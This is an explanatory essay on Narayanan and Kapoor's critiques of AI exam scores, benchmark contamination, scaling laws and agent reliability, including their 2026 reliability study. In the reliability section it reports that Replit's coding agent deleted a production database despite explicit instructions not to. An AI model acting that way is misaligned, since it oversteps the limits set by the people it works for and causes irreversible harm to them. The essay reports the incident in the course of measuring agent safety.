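# Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter essays on AI benchmarks, scaling and capability claims

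## The authors, their newsletter and the views they argued against

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton University who write a newsletter about artificial intelligence. In many of the essays, they consider what people can learn about a model's usefulness at work, or about what the next model will do, when a company announces that its AI model has passed a professional exam. From March 2023 onwards, they argued that people learn less than the companies and many forecasters supposed. The models changed enormously over the years of these essays, and their argument partly changed too.

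Narayanan is a professor of computer science and directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor worked as an engineer at Facebook before starting a doctorate at Princeton. He was still a doctoral student in 2024, when Princeton Engineering's *‘AI Snake Oil’* introduced the pair's book of that name. The newsletter had more than 75,000 readers by July 2026, according to the conference page for Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul.

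### From a slide deck to a research lab

The newsletter grew out of a talk that Narayanan gave at MIT in November 2019. Narayanan opened the slides, titled *How to recognize AI snake oil*, with the claim that much of what companies sell as AI "does not and cannot work". Narayanan was criticizing software that vendors said could predict people's futures. One product scored job applicants on their body language and speech patterns in a 30-second video, and Narayanan called it "an elaborate random number generator".

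Narayanan put the slides from his talk online on 19 November. People downloaded them tens of thousands of times, and within two days he had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book, as the pair recalled in *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*. He held off because he didn't think he understood the subject well enough. In autumn 2020 Kapoor took a course on the limits of prediction that Narayanan taught with the sociologist Matt Salganik. The two looked into an apparent exception to those limits, a series of papers in which AI predicted civil wars far better than older statistical methods. Every paper that reported this advantage contained errors, and once Narayanan and Kapoor corrected them, the new methods did no better than 20-year-old ones. Other researchers had cited the studies hundreds of times.

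Narayanan and Kapoor started the newsletter as *AI Snake Oil* in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. The "snake oil" in the title never quite referred to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Narayanan told VentureBeat in 2023 that they had always thought generative AI's progress was real, but were surprised by how fast it came and, above all, by the technology's success as a consumer product.

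In April 2025 they published a long essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By their own account, it quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done, and that September they renamed the newsletter after it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that their subject had moved from the present-day effects of AI to its medium-term future. They were also expanding the essay into a book for 2027. Some readers had taken "normal" to mean mundane, and they wrote that in an ideal world the title would have been "AI as Technology".

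The main dates since GPT-4 are these:

- **20 March 2023:** Narayanan and Kapoor's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, on OpenAI's use of exam scores.
- **June 2024:** an essay disputing that ever larger models would lead to human-level AI.
- **December 2024:** *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, on models that reason at length before answering.
- **15 April 2025:** *AI as Normal Technology*.
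- **9 September 2025:** the newsletter's new name.
- **February 2026:** a paper with Stephan Rabanser on how consistently AI agents perform.
- **April 2026:** the launch of CRUX, a project that sets AI long, messy tasks.
- **9 July 2026:** Narayanan's keynote in Seoul.
- **August 2026:** two case studies of AI agents attempting open-ended AI research.
- **10 November 2026:** *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, announcing STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a non-profit research organisation.

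### How developers build and test a model

A language model learns from training data, a large body of text that its developer collects up to a cutoff date. The original GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a cutoff of September 2021, so it had no information about 2022 unless the user supplied it.

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 mathematics problems with one point per correct answer. Contamination is the presence of the test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the answers can score well, but its score doesn't show whether it can solve problems it hasn't seen. Changing the names and numbers in a question may not help much if the model has seen the same puzzle with different details.

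Even an uncontaminated benchmark can lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to. A typing test, for example, can be fair and still be a bad way to choose a novelist. In slides for a talk on evaluation, Narayanan and Kapoor listed contamination and construct validity among the hard problems of testing language models, along with prompt sensitivity, which is how much a model's answers change with the wording of the question.

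Perplexity is a more basic measure of a language model than benchmark scores. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and lower is better. A model that assigns every correct word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely words. If it assigns 1/2 to one word and 1/8 to the next, the average is ln 4 and the perplexity is 4.

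A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the computation that went into training it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses a power law with a floor:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the average negative log probability, C is the training computation, b is a negative exponent, and c is the error that would remain however much computation the developer used. In an invented example, c is 1, the error above c also starts at 1, and each tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of the remaining excess, so b is about −0.097.

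| Training computation | L | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.00 | 7.4 |
| 10× | 1.80 | 6.0 |
| 100× | 1.64 | 5.2 |
| 1,000× | 1.51 | 4.5 |

The improvement is smooth and predictable but very expensive, because it requires exponentially growing inputs. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that people would normally take this requirement as proof that an approach was scaling badly. The formula also doesn't show what a model with a perplexity of 4.5 would be useful for. Emergent abilities, which are skills that larger models have and smaller ones lack, can appear without any visible kink in the curve.

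Model scaling means improving models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them), more data and more training computation. Inference scaling means using more computation when somebody runs the model. One way to do this is with a reasoning model, which its developer has trained to work through a problem at length before answering; OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. Another is to generate many answers from an unchanged model and keep the best. If a model solves a certain problem one time in ten, 20 independent attempts and a perfect way of recognising a correct answer raise its success rate to about 88%. Perfect recognition is hard to achieve outside checkable tasks, where someone can easily verify a result by running tests or checking a proof.

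An agent is a model that takes many steps with tools to finish a task, and a scaffold is the software around the model that lets it do so. To fix a bug, for example, the model proposes a change, the scaffold applies it, runs the tests and returns the error messages, and the model tries again. Reliability is whether a system that can do a task does it consistently, under small changes, and without serious failures. In the published text of the Seoul keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gives the example of an agent with 70% accuracy. It may succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, so a firm can give it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision.

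### The case for scores and trend lines

OpenAI introduced GPT-4 with exam results. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* claims "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks", including a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. The same sentence says that the model is less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios. Reporting such scores is still reasonable, because licensing bodies already use these exams to help decide who may practise, the results can be compared with human scores, and anyone can give the same test to the next model. Narayanan grants part of this. He said in Seoul that benchmarks are efficient, because a paper whose method beats the previous best is probably a good one, and nobody has to spend years reviewing it to find out.

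Leopold Aschenbrenner made a bolder argument from trends in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and later founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) describes his 165-page essay as speculative but useful as a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. Aschenbrenner's *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening chapter, argues that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant models as capable as experts that could work beside people as colleagues.

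He counted orders of magnitude, or tenfold steps. The computation developers used for training had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result at about the same rate. Together, the two trends make what he called effective compute grow roughly tenfold a year. Forethought, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar rate of about twelvefold.

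Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2, in 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student. GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times more raw computation, and better algorithms added a further gain of 10 to 100 times. By the end of 2027 he expected computation to grow another 100 to 1,000 times and algorithms to add another 10 to 1,000 times. Multiplied together, those ranges give a total gain of between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times. He settled on about 100,000 and inferred a second jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler. His own annual rates, compounded over four years, give only 10,000, so his estimate leans high. He also admitted that the analogy between computation and school years was highly imperfect.

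He also included "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that stop a model from using what it has already learned. Examples include letting the model reason step by step, giving it tools and building a scaffold around it. He expected this to turn chatbots into agents, and agents into something like "drop-in remote worker replacements".

The best reason to listen to him was the poor record of people who had bet that AI would stall. When researchers released MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them. By mid-2022 the figure was 50%, well above the top of the range that professional forecasters had given, and by 2024 it was over 90%. The example is a little awkward for him because the paper that introduced MATH had reached its pessimistic forecast by assuming that scaling trends would continue. It is therefore good evidence against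 betting that AI will stall, but weaker evidence for any particular trend line.

He did see one serious obstacle, the limited supply of training text. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large public archive of the web held about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. He wrote that progress would plateau without some new idea, but he expected the laboratories to find one.

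### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply has two independent parts, one of which concerns evidence. Narayanan told VentureBeat that figures such as a bar exam score "mean virtually nothing", because their value depends entirely on how closely the test matches the conditions in which people will use the system. Self-driving cars, for example, had looked nearly ready for years until companies put them on real roads. The pair considered trend lines no more reliable, since a trend line doesn't show where the trend will stop.

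The other part concerns society, and it would hold even if every benchmark score were sound. *AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products, and it expects transformative effects to take decades because each stage has its own speed limit. In Seoul, Narayanan presented the essay's framework in four parts. The last and slowest is adaptation, when organisations rebuild themselves around the technology.

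The strongest argument here comes from the history of electricity, and it applies directly to Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which did not work. The gains came when they realised that electricity could carry power to any point on the floor, and rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line. According to Narayanan, that took 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers, as well as new labour laws. A company that puts an AI agent into a job designed for a person may be making the same mistake the factory owners made at first.

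These arguments don't require a low opinion of the technology. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told the Seoul audience, and he described capabilities in software engineering and AI research as advancing very rapidly. The press still tends to present him as a debunker. *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines* (Lichtenberg, 2026), for example, credits him with years of puncturing Silicon Valley's grandest claims.

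In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that technical capabilities are easier to predict than social effects. Their example was Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, whose 2021 forecast had been eerily accurate about the technology and wrong about its effects on society. This was a considerable concession, because they had dismissed trend extrapolation a year earlier, and their argument now depends more on the claim that change will be slow. They call that "a very weak claim", one that many readers already accept without noticing. It is also hard to test quickly, because it is about decades, and many surprising years would not necessarily refute it.

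Both sides agree that recursive self-improvement might break the pattern. Aschenbrenner thought that AI systems able to automate AI research would set off intense feedback loops. Narayanan says his framework holds unless a discontinuity of this sort makes the future unlike the past, but he doubts that self-improvement would be enough. A new medicine needs clinical trials that often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and a more capable model in a laboratory does not shorten them. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "technological determinism" for the opposite view, that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks, and they find it among some of the AI industry's fiercest critics as well as its chief executives. They take the possibility of self-improvement seriously enough that the first question on STABL's research agenda is how to measure progress towards it.

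## What GPT-4's exam scores showed, and what to measure instead

Narayanan and Kapoor published *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* six days after OpenAI released the model, and called its exam results "the wrong answer to the wrong question". The answer might be wrong because GPT-4 may have seen the exam questions in training. Their second objection, that the question itself was wrong, has held up much better. Even if a model has never seen the questions on a bar exam, its score is weak evidence of how it would do a lawyer's work.

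### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

The best evidence of memorisation came from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. The engineer Horace He noticed that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September and solved none from after 12 September, which fits its training cutoff. That drop is too sudden to be explained by "easy" problems becoming harder over the years, which might have explained Horace He's result alone. When Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 the title of a problem, it also produced a link to the contest it came from. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have memorised the link.

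None of this affected OpenAI's published Codeforces score, because OpenAI had used recent problems, and GPT-4 had done very badly on them. But most of the other exams were publicly available, and Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to sort the questions by date. For those exams, readers had to rely on OpenAI's own contamination check, which the pair called "superficial and sloppy".

OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each test question and from the training text. It then picked three random strings of 50 characters from the question and looked for an exact copy of any of them in the training text. If it found one, it discarded the question and recalculated the score. Suppose an exam contains this invented question:

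> Maria buys 12 crates of apples at 7 dollars each and sells them all for 150 dollars. What is her profit?

Suppose also that the training data contain this one, with a worked solution:

> Deepak buys 15 crates of pears at 6 dollars each and sells them all for 200 dollars. What is his profit?

A model that had memorised the second solution would find the first question much easier. Without spaces, the longest string the two questions share is "dollarseachandsellsthemallfor", which has 29 characters. None of the three 50-character strings OpenAI picks can match, so the exam question counts as clean.

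Narayanan and Kapoor suggested comparing embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so two versions of the same question have embeddings that are close together. They saw no objective way to decide how close is too close. Any two bar exam questions are in a sense more like each other than like anything a lawyer does at work, so training on any exam questions could make a model look more useful than it is.

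Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably suspected that GPT-4 had seen test questions in training, but that probably doesn't explain its bar exam score. They conceded in a footnote that the exam seemed to be new. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported that GPT-4 took the July 2022 exam, which was given ten months after the model's training cutoff. Researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on paywalled medical licensing questions, which were less likely to be in the training data. Narayanan and Kapoor added a note to their essay accepting that this addressed several of their concerns, though the medical study still lacked any real-world evaluation.

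They had also cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who changed some details of an MBA exam question in a way that wouldn't fool a person and found that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got it wrong. A reader who gave Mitchell's version to GPT-4 reported in the comments on AI as Normal Technology that it answered correctly every time. Another reader guessed that OpenAI had added the rewordings to GPT-4's training data. Nobody outside the company could check this, which is a fair complaint about OpenAI, but it also means that a determined skeptic could attribute almost any success to contamination.

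New questions are a better test, and models now do well on them. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, OpenAI's models solved all 12 new problems and Google DeepMind's solved 10. These were far harder than the easy Codeforces problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, whose answers they could not have memorised. Contamination can still inflate the score on a particular benchmark, but it is no longer a general explanation of why models do well.

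### Why a lawyer's exam can mislead about a model

A bar exam is useful for people because passing it usually indicates other abilities. Someone who can analyse an unfamiliar contract dispute without any books has probably learned to reason about contracts, and can use that skill for a client. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the same inference works for a language model. A model's training data is so vast that it contains something close to almost any exam question, even a newly written one, so the model can get by with much shallower reasoning. Bar exams also reward subject knowledge, where models are strongest, and neglect practical skills that are harder to test. The pair credited the linguist Emily Bender with the general point that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when applied to bots.

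One reader objected that people cram for exams too, and that some who do well turn out to be bad at the job. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, and said the problem is worse with models because they memorise orders of magnitude more than a person could. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the one in their October 2023 talk on evaluation, where they said that human exams "tell us almost nothing" when applied to language models (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023).

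The best evidence for it came a year later, from Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, asked whom GPT-4 had actually beaten. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain where its "top 10%" came from. The figure roughly matches a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. Martínez compared GPT-4 with three other groups and estimated these percentiles:

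| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows assume that scores are normally distributed. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned the grading of its essays. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?*, the original researchers compared the essays with good answers from Maryland instead of using the official guidelines, and had no formal training in grading bar exams. The researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported.

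The human scores are also an imperfect basis for comparison. Martínez noted in a talk to New York lawyers that candidates only need to pass and so have little reason to aim higher, according to Alexander (2024), *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. GPT-4's reported total of 297 or 298 out of 400 was comfortably above even Arizona's high passing threshold of 273.

Among people who had passed the exam, GPT-4 ranked in the top third on multiple-choice questions but near the bottom on essays, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work. For construct validity, this difference matters more than the overall percentile, which concealed it.

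Weak validity is common well beyond law. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Almost all had a weakness in their definitions, tasks, scoring or conclusions. Among the benchmarks that defined the ability they were meant to test, 47.8% used a contested definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. One example in the review is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good score therefore doesn't show how a model would handle awkward numbers.

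These percentages are approximate because the reviewers did not always agree. On the 46 papers that two of them coded, agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, the coding would have to be extremely biased for the true figure for real-world tasks to be acceptable.

### When the prompt decides the result

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and a paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou seemed to confirm it. They had asked the March and June versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and the June version did far worse. In their AI as Normal Technology essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. They repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 so that the models couldn't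 take shortcuts. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases, neither version did the calculation. The March version listed the right divisors to try, then answered without trying them.

The two versions were therefore about equally bad, and because the test had only one correct answer, a change in behaviour looked like a loss of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Developers regularly fine-tune a model after the main stage of training, which can change its behaviour a great deal. Zou accepted part of the point in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, where he said it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were improving or declining. The distinction may be of little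 help to a company that has built a product on GPT-4, because a prompt that stops working breaks the product either way.

In the October talk, the pair returned to prompt sensitivity, discussing a study that had found a liberal bias in ChatGPT. Its researchers had used multiple-choice questions and another trick to force the model to give an opinion, so they may have measured the effect of their own prompts. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that a chatbot has no political bias that researchers can measure independently of the people who use it. They wanted companies to publish transparency reports and researchers to collect records of real conversations.

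### Measuring work

In their March 2023 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that researchers stop comparing professionals with bots and instead study professionals who use AI in their jobs. They thought that letting the human test-takers use the internet would make the comparison slightly fairer, but that it would still be the wrong comparison. They wanted qualitative studies first, because nobody yet knew which numbers to collect. For example, Scott Guthrie of Microsoft had reported that 40% of the code checked in by users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was AI-generated and unmodified. If this was mostly routine code that programmers would otherwise have copied and pasted, the productivity gain would be negligible.

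The essay also called the idea that ChatGPT would replace professionals "far-fetched". Coding agents now do much more than fill in routine code, so Narayanan has shifted his argument from individual tasks to whole jobs. In *What will be left for us to work on?* he estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. A model could in principle do all of the coding, and most of the job would remain.

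The group has since built tests closer to real work, including CORE-Bench and trials of open-ended research. Its more distinctive proposal is to measure reliability separately from capability. An agent can learn to do many more tasks without becoming much more reliable, and the group calls this difference the capability-reliability gap.

An average can't reveal this gap, as Narayanan's example of an agent with 70% accuracy shows. If researchers run every task five times, an agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks will pass all five runs on 70% of the tasks. An agent with an independent 70% chance on every attempt will pass all five on only about 17%, because 0.7⁵ is 0.168. Narayanan said that none of the agent benchmarks his team had examined distinguished between these two kinds of agent.

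### The 2026 reliability study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers have long separated average performance from dependability. They defined 12 metrics in four groups:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
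- Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The changes are tool failures, different data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The main score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence (from 0 to 1) and outcome (0 or 1).
- Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are.

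Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. For example, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the model's scores on one benchmark as 0.804, 0.695 and 0.922, respectively, which average 0.807. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

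They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA is a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions or made tools fail at random.

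Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability improved only slightly. In Seoul, Narayanan put the reliability gains at "five or ten percentage points". The agents coped well with broken tools, but on GAIA several did much worse when the researchers reworded the request. Mitchell's rewording trick therefore still worked on some models, though usually not on the best ones in the narrower airline tasks. Newer models had become better at estimating their overall success rate. On GAIA, however, most had become no better, or even worse, at telling which of their answers were wrong, which a user needs to know to decide what to check. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they had more ways to attempt a task.

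Newer measurements show the same pattern, but they also show how much depends on the choice of scale. These figures come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, specifically its pages for Google's models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2:

| Benchmark | Older model | Newer model | Accuracy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.78 → 0.82 |
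| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | 60.3% → 79.5% | 0.81 → 0.89 |

In percentage points, accuracy rose faster than reliability in every row, but reliability started closer to its maximum. It may be fairer to compare the share of the remaining shortfall that each new model removed. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro removed half of the shortfall in accuracy but only about a fifth of the shortfall in reliability, so the gap is large on either scale. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 removed 48% of the accuracy shortfall and about 42% of the reliability shortfall, so the gap is small. The case for a separate reliability problem is much stronger for open-ended tasks than for structured ones.

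The metrics have weaknesses too. In the February preprint, the formula for outcome consistency divided the sample variance of an agent's results on a task by p(1 − p), where p is its success rate. With five runs, this ratio is always 1.25 unless all five results agree, so an agent that failed once scored the same as one that failed three times. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave newsletter readers a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. That range predates a correction to the metric, so it shouldn't be compared with later figures.

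A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, strongly recommended the paper but questioned the equal weighting, since a bank would care far more about harmful errors than about variable computing costs. The reviewer also objected that the agents rated their own confidence and that another AI model judged the severity of their mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that they used only one scaffold for each benchmark and that others might give quite different results.

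A more basic objection is that reliability will follow from accuracy, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at perfect accuracy, but think high-stakes autonomous work would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track for that. They acknowledge that a straight line through their own data would reach 100% reliability in about three years, but they don't expect progress to be linear, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. If they are right, assistants whose work a person reviews will be useful long before anyone can safely let an agent work unsupervised on a production database.

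## Whether bigger models would keep getting better

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI scaling myths* in June 2024, a little over a year after GPT-4 came out. Developers had improved each generation of models largely by making the models bigger, and many people expected this to keep working until it produced AGI. The essay gives several reasons to doubt that, some of which have held up much better than others.

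### What scaling laws leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that scaling laws predict only perplexity, which is "more or less irrelevant to end users". Users care about emergent abilities, which no law governs. New abilities had come with scale so far, but nothing guaranteed that more would follow.

Outsiders could hardly test this while companies kept their perplexity figures secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released some. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that tracking this measure is "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI". The figures are log-perplexities (L in the earlier formula) on text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model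 that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These steps look small when converted into probabilities. On (geometric) average, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40%, and the mathematical model 47%.

Nobody could have predicted from a rise of seven percentage points that a model would start solving open problems, and Narayanan and Kapoor were right on this point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

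Perplexity can also rank models wrongly. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to OpenAI with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls perplexity an excellent research tool, but it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the developer rewards the model for good results. The figures below come from a Chinese report on his post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

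| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Still, calling text prediction "more or less irrelevant" was too strong. GPT-4.5, a larger model without o1's training in reasoning, beat GPT-4o by 10 points, and the model in the table that predicts text best is also the most capable. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) finds it fascinating how well text prediction still tracks performance as users perceive it.

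The relationship between pretraining loss and capability isn't stable, though. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Progress on capability scores did not speed up nearly as much. Some of the acceleration may be an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI's test set is small, and the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

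### Can a model go beyond its training data?

Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that emergence might stop if models learn only the tasks in their training data. More data would then stop helping once there were no new tasks left to add. They called the evidence incomplete but leaned towards this view because language models did badly on benchmarks built from unfamiliar tasks.

The best-known benchmark of this kind is ARC, a set of coloured grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them. In December 2024 ARC's creator, François Chollet, announced that o3 had scored 75.7%. That result isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, and Chollet's group has since released harder versions.

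Mathematics provides much stronger evidence. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The proof was machine-checked, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also had a refutation, and an internal Claude model had found its core algorithm without human input. A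 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

The case of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is especially hard to reconcile with the skeptical view. Many published results assumed the hypothesis, so a model that could only repeat its training data would have been more likely to restate it than to refute it.

A defender could answer that the proofs recombine techniques from the training data. They may, but so do most human proofs, and the predicted plateau matters less if recombination can produce results like these. A better defence is that developers got these results by adding reinforcement learning and letting the models compute for a long time on each problem, rather than by enlarging a text predictor. This supports a narrow claim about pretraining, but not the prediction that most readers would have taken from the essay.

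### Running out of text

Every developer needs training data, and by 2024 the leading ones had used most of what was easy to get. Some people hoped that transcripts of YouTube would add ten or a hundred times more. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the whole site held much less than the 15 trillion tokens that Meta had used for Llama 3. Their estimate is easy to check with a few assumptions:

- YouTube has about 150 billion minutes of video. At 150 words a minute, non-stop speech would come to 22.5 trillion words, or about 30 trillion tokens.
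- Much of the site is music, still images and video-game footage. If a fifth of the minutes contain usable speech, 6 trillion tokens remain.
- Narayanan and Kapoor expected the removal of duplicates and poor material to cut the total by at least another factor of ten. That leaves 0.6 trillion, or 4% of Llama 3's training data.

The share of usable speech is a guess, but even if every minute were clean speech, YouTube would add only twice as much training data as Llama 3 already had.

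But transcripts are a small part of the possible supply. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published that August, puts the indexed web at about 500 trillion words and estimates that images, audio and video could triple the data available. After allowing for quality and repeated use, its range for 2030 is 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, or roughly 27 to 1,300 times Llama 3's supply. The range is so wide mostly because little was known about the quality of the material. It is also compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's more careful point that data never simply runs out, but each further batch costs more.

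For a while their warning looked right. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Anthropic had a shorter plateau, with three successive Sonnet models at 0.279 on the company's own scale. Both companies' figures then fell sharply in 2026, and Anthropic's reached 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model.

The cause is uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, a shortage of text was probably not the main obstacle, but it may still become one. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of computation and data, predicts that natural text will run out around 2027–2029.

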